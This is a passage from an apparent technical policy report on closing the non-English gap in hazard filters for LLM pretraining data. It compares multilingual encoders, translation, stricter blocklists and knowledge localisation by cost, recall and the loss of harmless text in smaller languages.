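The most promising remedy is a classifier built on a multilingual encoder, the design that the *Apertus* team used to filter toxic text. *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection* (Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) showed that this design works on web-scale data, although it selected text for quality, not hazard. It used the same encoder, XLM-RoBERTa, which has 279 million parameters and covers 100 languages, and trained each language's classifier on up to 80,000 good examples and as many ordinary web pages. In tests in Chinese, German, French, Arabic and Danish, models trained on the encoder's selections did better on average than those trained on selections by fastText, a simpler method that runs on ordinary processors, and both did better than models trained on unfiltered data. With the encoder's selections, models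 matched the unfiltered baseline's score on a knowledge test using as little as 15% of the training tokens. The method was later extended to 20 languages.

Their system would need two changes to filter hazards. It scores a document from its first 512 tokens, which is reasonable for quality but would miss a hazardous section on page ten, so a hazard filter would have to split long documents and check every part. The filter also couldn't run only on documents flagged by an English blocklist, because the blocklist's misses would limit its recall. The developer would have to run the encoder on all the foreign text or translate the blocklist first.

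The computing is cheap. An encoder needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it processes. If 5% of a 15-trillion-token corpus, or 750 billion tokens, is multilingual, processing all of it with XLM-RoBERTa would cost about $1,400 at the price per operation in the protein study. Small models use graphics processors less efficiently, but even at a tenth of the efficiency it would cost $14,000.

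Labelled examples would cost more, judging by the $200,000 spent on the WMDP material, but a developer may not need a full set of examples for every language. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) found that classifiers trained on examples from many languages together gave the best results for Spanish and Chinese. Adding another pool of data slightly lowered the results for Arabic, so a developer would still have to measure recall in each language.

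Translating foreign text into English would let a developer use an existing English filter unchanged, but it costs far more. Idahl and colleagues used about 3.1 million hours on A100 graphics processors, which are older than the H100, to produce 2.2 trillion translated tokens with two large translation models. They translated out of English, but if translating into English takes the same compute, 750 billion tokens would need about a million hours, or roughly $2 million at an assumed $2 an hour. They also used much faster translation models with only 75 to 230 million parameters. Native speakers rated one family of these below the best large model but close to general-purpose language models. The small models translate one sentence at a time, but this matters less for a filter that only has to recognise a text's subject.

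Some non-English web text has already been translated into English. FineTranslations pairs each translated passage with its original and records which crawled page it came from. A developer could run an English hazard filter on the translations and remove the original versions of flagged pages from its own corpus. This would cover only part of the non-English text, because Hugging Face processed at most 50 billion tokens per language and used pages crawled between 2013 and 2024.

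Applying a stricter threshold to non-English text needs no new tools. If a quarter of the blocklisted terms still match after translation, removing every non-English document with at least one match, rather than at least two, would raise the blocklist's recall on those languages from about 43% to 77%. By the same rough method, it would remove about a tenth of all non-English documents, nearly all of them harmless.

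Dropping all non-English text closes the gap, and developers of English-only models already do this. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), an English-language filter left only 28.2% of the tokens in a pool of web data. A developer who wants a multilingual model can't drop all non-English text, but could drop only the technical part. That would preserve fluency but lose much of the model's scientific knowledge in those languages.

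Knowledge localisation is instead designed to work even when the classifier misses some hazardous text. Roland and colleagues' method works on the same principle as SGTM but adds a separate module for each sensitive subject, and the developer can switch off or delete these modules before release. They tested it on an 800-million-parameter model with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language as the sensitive subjects. When half of the training data had no labels, an ordinary filter left the model as good at the removed subjects as an unfiltered model that had completed 85% of its training. With their method, the figure was 60%.

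That is a large improvement for almost no extra training compute. As with SGTM, though, it may not carry over to non-English text, because the missing labels were spread throughout the data rather than concentrated in one language. Roland and colleagues also measured only how well the models predicted text, tested resistance with only about half a million tokens of fine-tuning, and warn that using the method in a commercial system would take significant engineering work.

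| Remedy | Computing cost for 750 billion foreign tokens | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Multilingual encoder | $1,400 to $14,000 | Needs labelled examples, and tests in each language |
| Translation with large models | About $2 million | Cost |
| Stricter blocklist rule | Close to zero | Removes about a tenth of foreign documents |
| Dropping all foreign text | None | The model loses the languages |
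| Knowledge localisation | Little beyond ordinary training | Untested when a whole language lacks labels |

The first two remedies work best together. The developer can set the encoder to flag anything even slightly suspicious, translate only the flagged documents, and use an English classifier to decide which to remove. If the encoder flags a tenth of the non-English text, translation costs about $200,000 with large models and much less with small ones. The second check would also keep many harmless documents that a strict encoder alone would remove.

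### Who loses when a filter removes too much?

Every hazard filter removes harmless text. If 1% of web documents contain proxy knowledge, about seven in every eight documents that the *Deep Ignorance* blocklist removed were harmless. English has enough text on most subjects to make up for the loss, but many other languages do not. Messmer and colleagues could keep just the best 10% of documents in Chinese, German and French, but they had to keep 56% in Arabic and 65% in Danish to have enough text for the same training run.

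A hazard filter is also more likely to remove documents about outbreaks, vaccines, laboratory safety and farm diseases, because they share much of their vocabulary with hazardous biology. If it discards most of these documents in Vietnamese, Vietnamese speakers get worse answers about local diseases, while English speakers notice no change. The model can't fully replace the missing text with what it learned in English, because knowledge transfers poorly between languages.

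The priority rule can understate this loss if the developer measures the harmless text removed as a share of the whole corpus. If a language makes up 0.1% of the corpus and a strict filter removes a tenth of its text, the corpus loses only 0.01% of its tokens, but the model loses a tenth of its training text in that language. A calculation fairer to its speakers would measure the loss separately for each language and give extra weight to text about health and farming. The smallest languages may be better off with a lenient filter or none, provided the developer first removes mislabelled English pages.

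Developers could replace some of what they remove with translations of English scientific text that has already passed the filter. In tests on five European languages, models that Idahl and colleagues trained on translated text matched the final score of models trained on native web text, using 72% fewer tokens. But models trained on native text scored higher throughout training on Norwegian idioms and cultural knowledge. Translation might therefore restore general biology fairly well, but not knowledge of local conditions, which English sources may never have covered.

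### Should the gap come early or late?

The strongest argument for acting early is that work on the English filter will never close this gap. Better English filtering makes the gap more important, because the break-even share falls as English recall rises. Under the central estimates, with 99.8% recall in English, someone willing to ask in every language could draw on three times as much leaked foreign text as leaked English text. The gap also weakens any claim that the model lacks the knowledge. These reasons easily justify a remedy that costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

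The argument for waiting is that the non-English share is small and that the people who would work on it are also needed for other gaps. A team that spends three months collecting labelled documents in Turkish and Polish can't spend that time on scanned papers or the final phase of training. Some developers also have more basic work to do. Reflection AI says that it filtered Beam's pretraining data for duplicates, personal information and sexual content, and that detection of individual harms will come in future. When a developer has no hazard filter, non-English text is only a small part of the hazardous material that gets through.

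Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different amounts of effort. The priority rule easily justifies running a multilingual encoder over the five or ten languages with the most technical text, but not aiming for 98% recall in fifty languages, at least when the corpus is mainly English. Each additional language takes nearly as much work as the last and has a smaller amount of hazardous text.

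### A ranking for each kind of developer

The order of priorities in this table depends on the central estimates, including a transfer efficiency of 0.1 and an English blocklist that catches 40% of hazardous non-English text.

| Developer | Assumptions | Order of work |
|---|---|---|
| Has no hazard filter yet | The corpus is mainly English | 1. An English filter, run on all text whatever its language label. 2. Extra checks on late-stage data. 3. A multilingual encoder. |
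| English-only model, open weights | About 0.1% of hazardous text is foreign | 1. Late-stage and scientific data. 2. English misses and hazardous passages. 3. Resistance to fine-tuning. 4. Foreign text. |
| About 5% multilingual text, open weights | About 1% of hazardous text is foreign | 1. Late-stage and scientific data, in every language. 2. A multilingual encoder for the largest languages. 3. English misses and hazardous passages. 4. Resistance to fine-tuning. |
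| 40% or more non-English text | At least 7% of hazardous text is foreign | 1. Filters for the largest non-English languages. 2. Late-stage data. 3. English misses. |
| Further trains another developer's model | The base model's data can't be changed | 1. A filter for the new data, in its own languages. 2. Tests of the base model in all its major languages. |
| Hosts its own model, with a search tool | The weights stay secret | 1. Checks on search results and answers. 2. English misses. 3. Foreign text. |

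Fine-tuning is a serious threat to open models, but resistance to it ranks low because researchers have tested suppression and localisation only on fairly small models. A developer with money for experiments could reasonably rank it higher. For hosted models, filtering is one safeguard among several. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that several companies added safeguards against biological misuse to new models in 2025. Those safeguards also have to work in every language, and they cover retrieved text, which a pretraining filter can't.

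The third row is the least certain. If a tenth of a large science collection is not in English, about 6% of all hazardous text could get through in other languages, compared with 1.8% in English, and the multilingual encoder would come first. Measuring the non-English share takes one pass with a language identifier, so a developer should do it before setting priorities.
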